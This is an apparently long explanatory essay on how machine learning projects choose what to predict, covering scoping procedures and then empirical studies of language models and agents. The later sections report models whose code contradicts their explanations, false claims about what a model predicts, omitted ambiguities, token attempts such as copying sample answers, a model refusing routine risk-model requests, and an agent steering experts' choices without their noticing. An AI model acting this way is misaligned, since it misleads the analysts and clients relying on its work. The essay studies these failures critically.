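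The changes people can live with may depend on who has power. At one consultancy, partners who had known its late founder had much more influence than the other partners, and only changes they supported were likely to succeed. Checkland and Poulter want groups to study such differences in power openly, which should help changes last. But the job centre's clients might still have to accept whatever its officials preferred.

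Checkland and Poulter base their confidence in the method on hundreds of studies, but they don't compare it with other methods. They argue that no human situation happens twice, so they ask only that outsiders be able to trace how a study reached its conclusions. This makes it hard to tell whether the method leads to better decisions than a good chairperson would. Parts of the method should still be testable. For example, researchers could test whether groups that draw rich pictures list more objectives than groups that don't, much as Bond and colleagues tested their warnings.

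Reisman and Oral (2005) criticize supporters of soft systems methodology for treating it and traditional systems thinking as mutually exclusive. The job centre could use both. Suppose its discussions lead someone to propose programme D, which adds follow-up visits to A at no extra cost. D places people in 35 days, and 60 per cent still have work after a year. On linear versions of the original scales, it scores 0.83 on speed and 0.80 on retention, so it beats both A and B when speed has between about 19 and 83 per cent of the weight. A finance official who puts 70 per cent of the weight on speed and a client who puts 30 per cent on it would both choose D, even though they would still disagree about what a job centre is for.

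## Project scoping procedures and the decision not to build

A job centre can list its objectives and compare programmes only while it is still free to choose, but managers have often promised a model by the time a data scientist joins a machine learning project. Several groups have therefore written procedures for deciding what to build, and whether to build anything, before modelling starts. The procedures differ in which questions must be answered, who answers them, and what would stop the project.

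### Why projects start with the wrong problem

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), the research institute RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience. They most often blamed leaders who had misunderstood the problem or explained it badly. In one example, managers ask for a model to set a product's price. They want the most profitable price, but the team builds one that finds the price that sells the most units. Suppose the product costs $6 to make and sells 1,000 units at $8 or 700 at $10. The model picks $8, which earns $2,000, although $10 would earn $2,800.

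Most of the people RAND interviewed were not managers, and RAND acknowledges that this may have led them to blame managers too readily. The study also did not compare failed projects with successful ones. If leaders of successful projects misunderstood the problem just as often, misunderstanding would not explain the failures. RAND's widely repeated figure that over 80 per cent of AI projects fail comes from other people's estimates, not from the interviews.

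Scoping a project is hard even for people with technical training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage of a project can cause harm, groups had half an hour to define a predictive task, describe a harm, and suggest its cause and a remedy. In the organ transplant group, some students wanted to decide who *should* receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who *would*. The child welfare group thought a tool might have harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, although one was "Black". The exercise was short and no other class tried a different method, so it gives no evidence that a checklist would have helped.

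Looking for causes after a model is in use can take too long. Black and colleagues recount an investigation of the lender Upstart, whose model approved Black and white applicants at different rates. The investigators tried one combination of input features after another until they found a less discriminatory model. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated the original model.

### From a business goal to a modelling task

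The best-known procedure is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a group of companies published in 2000. In its first phase, business understanding, the analyst determines the business objectives, assesses the situation (including costs, benefits and risks), turns the objectives into data mining goals, and writes a plan. In the guide's example of a data mining goal, the business wants to sell more from its catalogue to existing customers, so the analyst sets out to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given their past purchases, personal details and the item's price.

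CarCorp's difficulties arose within that third task, and the guide offers little help with it. Even the widget example is doubtful, because a customer who would buy ten widgets anyway gets a high prediction, but sending that customer another catalogue gains the company nothing. In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) observe that processes like CRISP-DM often begin with defining the predictive task, but that teams tend to define it without a clear method, while discussing data preparation or model type.

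The scoping guide from Data Science for Social Good, a programme that runs data projects with governments and charities, adds a useful step in which a team defines the actions its project will inform. This step comes after the team sets its goals and before it identifies the data it has and needs, then plans the analysis. Wisconsin's dropout warnings might have run into trouble at this step, because the state had few interventions that reliably kept students in school. But a team can name an action without knowing whether it works, so "Counsellors will meet high-risk students" would satisfy the guide even if the meetings had no effect.

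### Whether to work on the problem at all

In his talk slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Varshney (2020) starts a project with three questions: whether the problem is the right one to solve, whether solving it will cause any injustice, and what the objectives are. He advises teams to consult a panel of people with diverse views. One of his examples is a model for a company that sells solar power on instalments in rural India. The model predicts which applicants will finish paying and which will have their systems repossessed. If people miss payments because they have money only after the harvest, the company could change the due dates instead of rejecting these applicants.

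Varshney's book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) arranges scoping questions in four levels of value alignment. The first is whether to work on the problem at all, and if the answer is no, the other three are unnecessary. Those three are which aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness or robustness, matter in this case, how to measure them, and what range of results is acceptable.

The first level is needed because a project can be technically sound and still be wrong to pursue. An employer might predict very accurately which workers will join a union, and no test of the model's accuracy would give the employer a reason to stop. At least one value judgement therefore has to come before the technical work. But an answer at the first level often needs some diagnosis too. The solar company, for example, cannot tell whether it has the right problem until it knows why people miss payments.

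Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* why teams seldom ask whether to build at all. Computer scientists usually start with a technical system and then consider more of its surroundings, so the option of building nothing never comes up. They call this the solutionism trap. They think modelling is the wrong approach when people disagree about what is fair or keep changing their minds, and when a good model would need more information than anyone could collect. For courts, they suggest asking whether "failure to appear" is in practice a proxy for being poor.

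The first of these conditions, taken strictly, would rule out models in nearly every public service, but officials would still have to make the decisions without them. The objection is strongest where software would lock in a definition that judges or voters could otherwise revise.

### Questions for an oracle

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue that validity should be considered before values, because if a model does not predict what its developers intended, it may be impossible to align it with anyone's values later, and trying may backfire.

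One protocol, proposed in outline, has five parts. A team describes the decision, then answers questions about construct validity, whether the inputs have a defensible causal connection to the outcome, and whether the results will hold for the people the model will be used on. Finally, the team weighs any weaknesses against the expected benefits.

The central question is what the team would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. A child welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then lists the outcomes in its records and considers which people's outcomes are likely to differ from the oracle's answer. One candidate is a new report within six months, but people report poor families and families of colour more often regardless of the true risk. Another is removal from home within two years, but it has the selective labels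 problem discussed above. The team also compares the people in the data with the people the model will score. In this hypothetical example, the records run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the law began to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so later calls may differ from earlier ones.

In the example answer to the final part, the model would summarize records that hotline workers have no time to read. That answer could end the project, since a well-designed summary might meet this need without predicting anything.

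At CarCorp, the oracle question would have been whether a lead would bring a dealer business or, better, whether the dealer would keep buying leads. Comparing either question with the project's eventual target, credit scores, would have shown how far the project had drifted. But the staff already knew that dealers' decisions were a better target and had recommended collecting data on them. Writing down the oracle question would not have given them that data or persuaded anyone to wait for it.

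Coston and colleagues say that validity and values overlap, and their own example shows why. People may disagree about whether a child is neglected if the child is often left alone while a parent works a night shift. The team has to settle that before it can put the question to the oracle.

The *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to public agencies. Kawakami and colleagues trace many failures of public-sector AI to early decisions such as problem formulation, and say that agencies lack a systematic way to decide whether to go ahead with a project. They developed the guidebook with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Its questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, limits of the data and models, and how the organization will govern the system.

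| Procedure | Main question | Who answers | What could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM, first phase | What does the business want, and what should analysts predict? | Analyst and client | Costs that outweigh the benefits |
| Social-good scoping guide | What action will the analysis inform? | The organization and its data scientists | No action to improve, or no suitable data |
| Four levels of value alignment | Should anyone work on this problem? | The problem's owner, with advice from a diverse panel | A "no" at the first level |
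| Validity protocol | How far is the available outcome from the one people care about? | Developers, managers, frontline staff and community members | A gap the group finds unacceptable |
| Guidebook for public agencies | Should the agency go ahead, and on what conditions? | Agency staff in different roles | The group's own decision |

None of the entries in the last column is a fixed pass mark. In each case, the people who want the project may also decide whether the answers are good enough.

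### Trying out a target in a meeting

A team cannot tell from discussion alone whether its data will support a prediction target. Finding out usually takes weeks of programming, and by then the team may be reluctant to change course. Sivaraman and colleagues built the software Tempo to let teams test targets quickly enough to do so alongside conversations with experts.

In Tempo, a data scientist uses a simple query language to specify when the model should make a prediction, for whom, from what information and about what outcome. One specification has the model predict, at the end of each hospital stay, whether the patient will return within 30 days, using the past 180 days of records. Tempo trains a rough model and lists groups of cases that have unusual outcomes or predictions, with simple rules describing each group. An expert who cannot program can then say whether the groups make sense.

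Sivaraman and colleagues tried it in three projects, with eight participants giving feedback. In one, a start-up wanted to predict which browser tabs people would return to. The first versions of the target counted any return after at least five minutes or at least an hour. The product manager thought it would be more useful to predict returns after an hour but before some later limit, because those were the tabs worth keeping open. The researchers changed the target to a return between one and five hours later, and the model was about as accurate as before.

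The second project, at a hospital system, predicted whether patients with sepsis would get vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the next eight hours. A data analyst noticed that the groups with the highest predictions had all received these drugs already, which their doctors knew. The analyst excluded patients given the drugs in the previous eight hours, and a colleague then excluded anyone who had ever had them. This removed the least useful predictions, but the model still predicted what doctors do, which may differ from what patients need.

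The third project concerned patients receiving health care at home after leaving hospital. The first model of readmission had an AUC of 0.585, and according to Tempo, a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was enough to approximate it. A pharmacy expert found this completely unsurprising and suggested looking for preventable causes within each disease. The team tried a model for kidney patients alone, but the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance. Sivaraman and colleagues attributed this to having only 1,849 patients and dropped the idea.

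More patients might not have helped. Suppose half of all patients have kidney disease, and 30 per cent of them return to hospital, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. A model that uses only kidney disease status to predict returns has an AUC of about 0.61 among all patients. Among kidney patients alone, its AUC is exactly 0.5, however many there are, because they all have the disease and so receive the same prediction. The AUC may therefore have been low because the team had not yet included the right information, such as whether patients took their medicines. A quick trial can save a team from a bad project, but it can also lead the team to give up too early.

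A clinical pharmacist then asked what anyone would do with the prediction, since insurers largely determine where patients go after hospital, and suggested using a model to argue with insurers instead. The team planned to predict readmission with the destination, home care or a nursing facility, as one of the inputs, and see for which patients the destination mattered most. This is a question about treatment effects, so if doctors send frailer patients to nursing facilities, the model could make the facilities look harmful. The team would need to guard against this, as in any analysis of past decisions.

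Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the third project did not end with a workable target. They also did most of the data preparation and early modelling themselves, and did not compare Tempo with ordinary meetings. The projects show that experts can find serious faults in a rough model within one session, but it is less clear how much this depended on Tempo.

### What European law will require

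Most scoping procedures are voluntary, but since 2019 Canada has required government agencies to assess the impact of the algorithms they use. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess job applicants or people's credit. Developers must have data governance practices that cover their design choices and the origin, labelling and cleaning of the data. They must also state their assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", and check the data for suitability, gaps and harmful biases.

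If CarCorp were in Europe and predicted credit scores, these rules would probably apply to it. It would have to state what it assumed a score above 500 represented. Article 10 covers the data for a system that someone has already decided to develop, so it would not require CarCorp to show that better leads would keep dealers from leaving, or that a model was the right remedy. Developers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

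*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It will be some years, then, before anyone can study whether the rules change what developers build.

### Whether the procedures change decisions

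None of these proposed procedures comes with a comparison between projects that followed it and similar projects that did not. One reason may be that such a study would have to be large. If organizations normally drop 10 per cent of proposals before modelling and a procedure would raise that to 20 per cent, a trial would need about 200 proposals in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is more than most agencies see in years. Even then, a higher rate would be an improvement only if the extra proposals deserved to be dropped. It would be easier to give teams invented proposals with known flaws, such as a proxy that understates one group's needs, and count how many they catch with and without the procedure.

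Some evidence suggests that a checklist can reveal a doubtful prediction target. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) begin the checklist in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* by asking whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. They applied it to four widely used hospital readmission models and raised concerns about the target of every one, because readmission measures how much care people use, which depends on insurance and access as well as illness.

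However, the imaginary hospital wanted to reduce readmissions, and readmission is close to the right target for that purpose. Whether the concern is justified depends on whether the hospital really wants fewer readmissions or healthier patients. The checklist is more useful if it starts that discussion than if someone writes "some concern" beside all four models and moves on to choosing one. The pilot could not show which would happen, because the researchers filled in the checklist themselves for an imaginary hospital.

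Coston and colleagues object that the yes-or-no items in checklists leave little room for deliberation, and that a list of steps to complete before release encourages people to "deploy by default". They want teams to ask whether a model is appropriate at all. But a team under pressure can give that question a vague answer as easily as it can tick a box.

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) call standard dataset and model documentation "nowhere near enough" unless organizations also change how they work. They propose adapting the assurance cases that engineers use in industries such as aviation, in which a team states a claim, sets out the argument for it, and attaches evidence to each step. For the hospital algorithm, one claim would have been that patients with equal predicted costs are about equally sick, and a reviewer could have seen that no evidence supported it. The method's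 weakness is that the team starts with a conclusion it hopes to defend, so it works best when someone outside the team examines the case.

Forms for data scientists also help little when their managers make the mistake, as RAND's interviews suggest they often do. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) recommends that ethics toolkits help practitioners make the case to leaders for more time and resources, and work with people from non-technical backgrounds. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) advises organizations to seek public input while they are still conceiving a project, when they can most easily rethink it. According to Data & Society (2023), public input in other fields has sometimes led to the rejection of proposals that communities did not support.

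A scoping procedure is harder to treat as paperwork if the team writes down in advance what would make it stop the project. If the coeliac team had agreed at the start not to go ahead without test results from patients whom no doctor had suspected of having coeliac disease, it could have stopped before training its first model.

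## How language models formulate problems

To agree in advance on what would stop a project, a team must know which choices it is making. Those choices are harder to notice when an analyst gives a language model a dataset and asks for a predictive model, because the language model may return working code with the outcome to predict and the records to learn from already chosen.

### Three requests for a risk model

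Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for decision dependency when they write such code. This problem is suitable for testing because it has known remedies, such as training only on people who got no help, and readers can check whether the code uses one of these remedies.

The three settings were a child welfare hotline that wants to know which children will be reported again if it does not investigate, a health system that wants to know what patients will cost if it does not enrol them in a care programme, and an employment service that wants to know what people will earn without job training. In each case, the data also included people who had received the intervention.

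Each request for a Python model included a description of the task, an explanation of the columns and ten rows of data. The hotline request mentioned that investigated families had received services such as counselling and home visits, so a careful reader had enough information to notice the problem. Zhang and Coston then added one of seven levels of guidance, from none to full instructions.

The researchers sent each request 30 times to each of 11 models. In August 2026 they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. In September they added five newer models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This produced 9,240 responses, including those for a second version of the hotline data. Opus 4.8 scored them all without running the code. One of the researchers scored 105 responses from newer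 models by hand and agreed with Opus 4.8 about the code in 104 of them.

The table gives the share of hotline responses whose code used a suitable method.

| Guidance added to the request | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% |
| How investigations may affect outcomes, and when staff will use the score | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with a brief mention of risk without investigation | 56% | 99% |
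| The same, with that risk spelled out | 68% | 100% |
| The target in mathematical notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93% | 100% |
| An instruction to train only on uninvestigated cases | 99% | 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the instruction together | 99% | 100% |

Without guidance, the newer models wrote suitable code in 34 of 150 hotline responses, 3 of 150 healthcare responses and 117 of 150 employment responses. The older models wrote none in the hotline and healthcare settings and did so in 36 of 180 employment responses, 29 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models also differed greatly from each other. Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the 34 suitable hotline responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 produced none.

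Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because researchers have used that dataset for decades to study the effects of job training, and the models may have learned from their papers. The healthcare data came from the study of the health-cost algorithm, and 276 of the newer models' 1,050 healthcare responses named that source or related work. Knowledge of that study would not necessarily have helped, since its main lesson is that cost is a poor proxy for need. A model could repeat that lesson and still overlook the effect of enrolment.

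The healthcare result is the worst of the three, but the error probably mattered least there. Only 0.9 per cent of the patients were in the care programme, so even halving their costs would have barely changed the average recorded cost. In the hotline data, the county had investigated 51 per cent of the families. The average risk of a new report was 30 per cent without an investigation and 10 per cent with one. If the investigated families were otherwise like the rest, a model trained on everyone would predict an average risk of about 20 per cent instead of 30.

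A plain description of the setting raised the newer models' total to 448 suitable responses out of 450. For the hotline, the description said that investigations may protect children, that the code could learn from past screening decisions, and that the finished model must not require the decision as an input. An analyst who writes all that has already noticed the decision dependency. The result shows that newer models can use a hint from someone who understands the problem, but an analyst who doesn't understand it would be less likely to include the hint.

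### When the explanation and the code disagree

Many responses explained the problem in prose but did not fix it in the code. The table covers the newer models without guidance, with 150 responses in each setting.

| Setting | Suitable code | Problem explained but not fixed | Of those, with a clear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 34 | 86 | 63 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 60 | 25 |
| Employment | 117 | 21 | 21 |

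In one employment response, the code fit a model to everyone's earnings, including those of people who had taken the job training. The response also included an explanation that the model did not estimate earnings without the job training. GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in 28 of its 30 hotline responses but did not fix it in any of them.

The hotline request specified a model of recorded new reports, but that is the wrong model for the request's stated purpose of informing future screening decisions. The responses can still be defended because they built what was requested, and a clear warning discloses what the model predicts. The warning also has to reach the people who use the scores. If an analyst copies the code into the county's system without the explanation, a hotline worker will see only a number labelled "risk".

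Sometimes the explanation was false. One older model trained a predictor on both investigated and uninvestigated families but claimed to rank cases by their risk "if a case were not screened in". Among the older models, such misleading claims rose from 3.8 per cent of responses without guidance to 8.1 per cent with a description of the setting. This is probably because the description supplied the right words for the target, which a weak model could repeat without changing its method. The newer models made such claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses with a description.

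A model's stated confidence does not establish whether it avoided the problem, since its answer can change with the form of the question. In a follow-up with the older models, Zhang and Coston asked how confident each was that its choice of training data avoided the problem, once as a percentage and once as a choice of categories. Both times, the model could instead reply that the code made no attempt to avoid it. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model gave that reply when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when given categories, although the code was the same.

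Zhang and Coston therefore advise analysts to check the code itself, including which columns it treats as the outcome and the decision, which records it trains on, and how it weights them. They have not tested this advice with working analysts.

Even suitable code depends on assumptions, and the responses rarely stated them. When the request simply told the models to train on uninvestigated cases, 13 of 534 suitable responses from older models and 95 of 450 from newer ones named an assumption behind the method. An analyst relying on these responses would usually not be warned that the method fails if hotline workers had reasons for their decisions that the records leave out.

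A few responses questioned the project itself. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to build a model of individual children in 43 of its 420 hotline responses, citing concerns about ranking children and families, and offered totals for the whole county instead. GPT-5 declined once, and the newer models never did. The same request to GPT-5.6 Sol could produce a refusal or a finished risk model, so a team that sent the request only once might not see the objection.

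GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since replaced GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The newest models may do better without guidance, given how much results improved between the two earlier groups of models, but Zhang and Coston's figures don't cover them.

### Two columns called "value"

In the hotline study, the request named the outcome column. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle requests that do not make clear what to predict. Agents are language models that can write, run and correct code without help.

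The researchers began with 51 prediction tasks that had a clear target. In one, the agent had to predict how many bicycles people would hire, and the data had a column called "count". They renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value".

The decoy had to be as believable as the real target. The researchers picked features that had little to do with the target and added them up to score each row. They then sorted the rows by score, lowest first, and assigned them the real target's values in ascending order, so the decoy contains the same numbers as the target, attached to different rows. They added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well, although the match was not close in every task. As a check, they tried six ways of guessing the real target, including asking other language models, and none did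 clearly better than chance.

The five agents built a valid model of the wrong target in 39 to 63 per cent of runs. These rates are a poor measure of their skill, because nobody could do much better than guess the target. The real target was val_1 in 31 tasks and val_2 in 20, so an agent that always picked val_1 would have been wrong 39 per cent of the time, and one that always picked val_2, 61 per cent.

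More tellingly, the agents hardly ever mentioned the ambiguity in their answers. They could not ask questions in these runs, but they could have noted that they had chosen one of two possible columns. According to the paper's introduction, they never did, although its detailed audit gives a figure of no more than 4 per cent of final answers. Some agents acknowledged the ambiguity in their working but left it out of the answer. A client would have received a working model of the wrong quantity and had no reason to suspect it.

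In another 61 tasks, the target was clear but the researchers removed the scoring rule, so the agent had to choose its own objective. In one task scored by AUC, an agent submitted yes-or-no answers, which lose most of the ranking that AUC measures. Agents pursued an unintended objective in 5 to 18 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. In another 8 to 49 per cent, they made no real attempt, for instance copying a sample answer or predicting the same value for everyone.

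### The value of one question

Stoisser and colleagues then let each agent ask one question of fewer than 50 words before it started. Another language model, which had access to the right answer, replied truthfully but only to what the agent had asked.

| Model behind the agent | Wrong target, no question possible | Wrong target, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% |
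| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these runs, so the exact rates are out of date. The test also makes asking questions look easier than it is. At CarCorp, the business team had not agreed on what made a good lead, so asking about it would have started an argument.

The agents were poor at judging when to ask. When the instructions encouraged questions, they also asked about tasks that were already clear, and 88 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions about targets were about style. When the instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on targets, asking in 94 per cent of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. But when the scoring rule was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked about it, and Haiku asked in only 5 per cent of tasks.

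The rule for false alarms and misses applies here too. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a client's time and a wrong target wastes a 40-hour week. Asking is then worthwhile if the agent would otherwise have more than a 1 in 480 chance of getting the target wrong. By that standard, developers should accept many needless questions, but not so many that clients stop reading them.

Problems in real projects can also be harder to notice than the one in this test. With two columns called val_1 and val_2, it is obvious that something is missing, but the hospital's data had a total cost column that looked like a sensible target. Neither *Ambig-DS* nor the hotline study tests whether a language model would object to using cost as a measure of need.

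### Problems that clients had paid to solve

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like deliveries and factory schedules. An analyst in this field must turn a client's wishes into an objective and a set of constraints. The 31 tasks came from paid projects in ten industries, worth $3.68 million in total. Agents got the client's original documents, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client at any time. The simulated client gave facts about the business but no technical advice.

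A solution counted as feasible only if it satisfied every constraint in every test case. The researchers gave infeasible solutions a score of zero and scored feasible ones by comparing their quality with that of the expert solution the client had accepted, so experts score 1 by definition. Of the 11 models, Grok 4.6 scored highest, at 0.87, with 88 per cent of its solutions feasible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.85, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.77 and the weakest model scored 0.44.

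When the agents produced a feasible solution, it was usually about as good as the expert's. Of Grok's 13.5-point shortfall, 11.6 points came from plans that broke a constraint. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because another expert given the same task and documents might not score 1 either.

The researchers also traced the sources of errors, and faulty programming was the most common source for only two of the 11 models. For Opus 5, 43 per cent of errors concerned fixed constraints. For Grok 4.6, 69 per cent concerned either the objective or what the planner would know when making the decision.

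A program can run without errors even when the problem is formulated wrongly, as in this invented example. A factory asks for a schedule that minimises late deliveries. One schedule makes a single order ten days late, and another makes five orders one day late each. A program that minimises total days of delay picks the second, because its total is 5 days rather than 10. If the factory pays a fixed penalty for each late order, the first is better.

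The agents put between 87 and 98 per cent of their questions to the client before writing any code to solve the problem. The rarer late questions seem to have been more useful. Between 11 and 37 per cent of the questions asked before coding, depending on the model, led to the confirmed solution of a specific problem. For Hy4 Preview, 71 per cent of the questions asked with a complete draft that had not yet passed the model's own checks did so. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because late questions are few and usually arise from a fault the agent has already found. But the pattern fits Rittel and Webber's view that people discover what they need to know by trying out solutions, and the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed worked in much the same way.

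These results cover models from the summer and early autumn of 2026. They don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the gap between models and experts may have narrowed.

### Whose choice it was

Analyses can differ even when they have the same target. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), as described by Zhang and Coston, AI analysts given the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate reached different estimates and conclusions. Switching to another model, or telling it to act as a different kind of analyst, shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed the researchers' check of their methods. A team that runs one agent once will see only one of these results and have no sign of the others.

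Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an experienced analyst will make the important choices and leave only the coding to the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), the research paper behind that post, reports a randomized trial of this assumption with 50 people who do causal analysis. Participants used Anthropic's coding agent to help them advise an imaginary farming cooperative on whether to extend or end an advisory service for its members.

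The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Others concerned the method of comparison and which farms to include. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know about the coin toss.

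The choice of measure alone can reverse the advice. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain in productivity of about 3 to 4 per cent. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6 per cent and costs by 5 per cent. Yield per dollar then rises by 1.06/1.05 − 1, or about 1 per cent, so the service meets the board's target if productivity is measured as yield per hectare but not if it is measured as yield per dollar.

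Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have meant no influence. For the outcome measure, the figure was 92 per cent. The agent also favoured a randomly chosen final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The agent influenced the recommendation more through the four earlier analytical choices. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favoured in those choices, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. This prediction result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the 86 per cent figure.

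Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A manager who asked a participant why the analysis used yield per hectare would probably have heard a good reason without learning that an agent had suggested it.

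Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake, and it may have been sensible overall. IT之家 reports that 6 per cent of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it, although it does not say how the researchers chose who worked alone. People might defer just as readily to a confident colleague, but thousands of teams can use the same model. If it tends to choose one measure, their studies will agree for a reason unrelated to farming.

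The trial covered only one invented case, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. A newer model's arguments might well be more persuasive, which would make the problem worse.

According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the best arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. An analyst who heard both arguments would at least know that there was a choice to make.

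Expertise may also help by changing how people divide up the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals with varying data science experience, who thought aloud while using the same agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they finished less. The pattern is tentative with only 20 people, but an employer who graded the test by how much each candidate finished would have tended to hire those more likely to produce invalid solutions.
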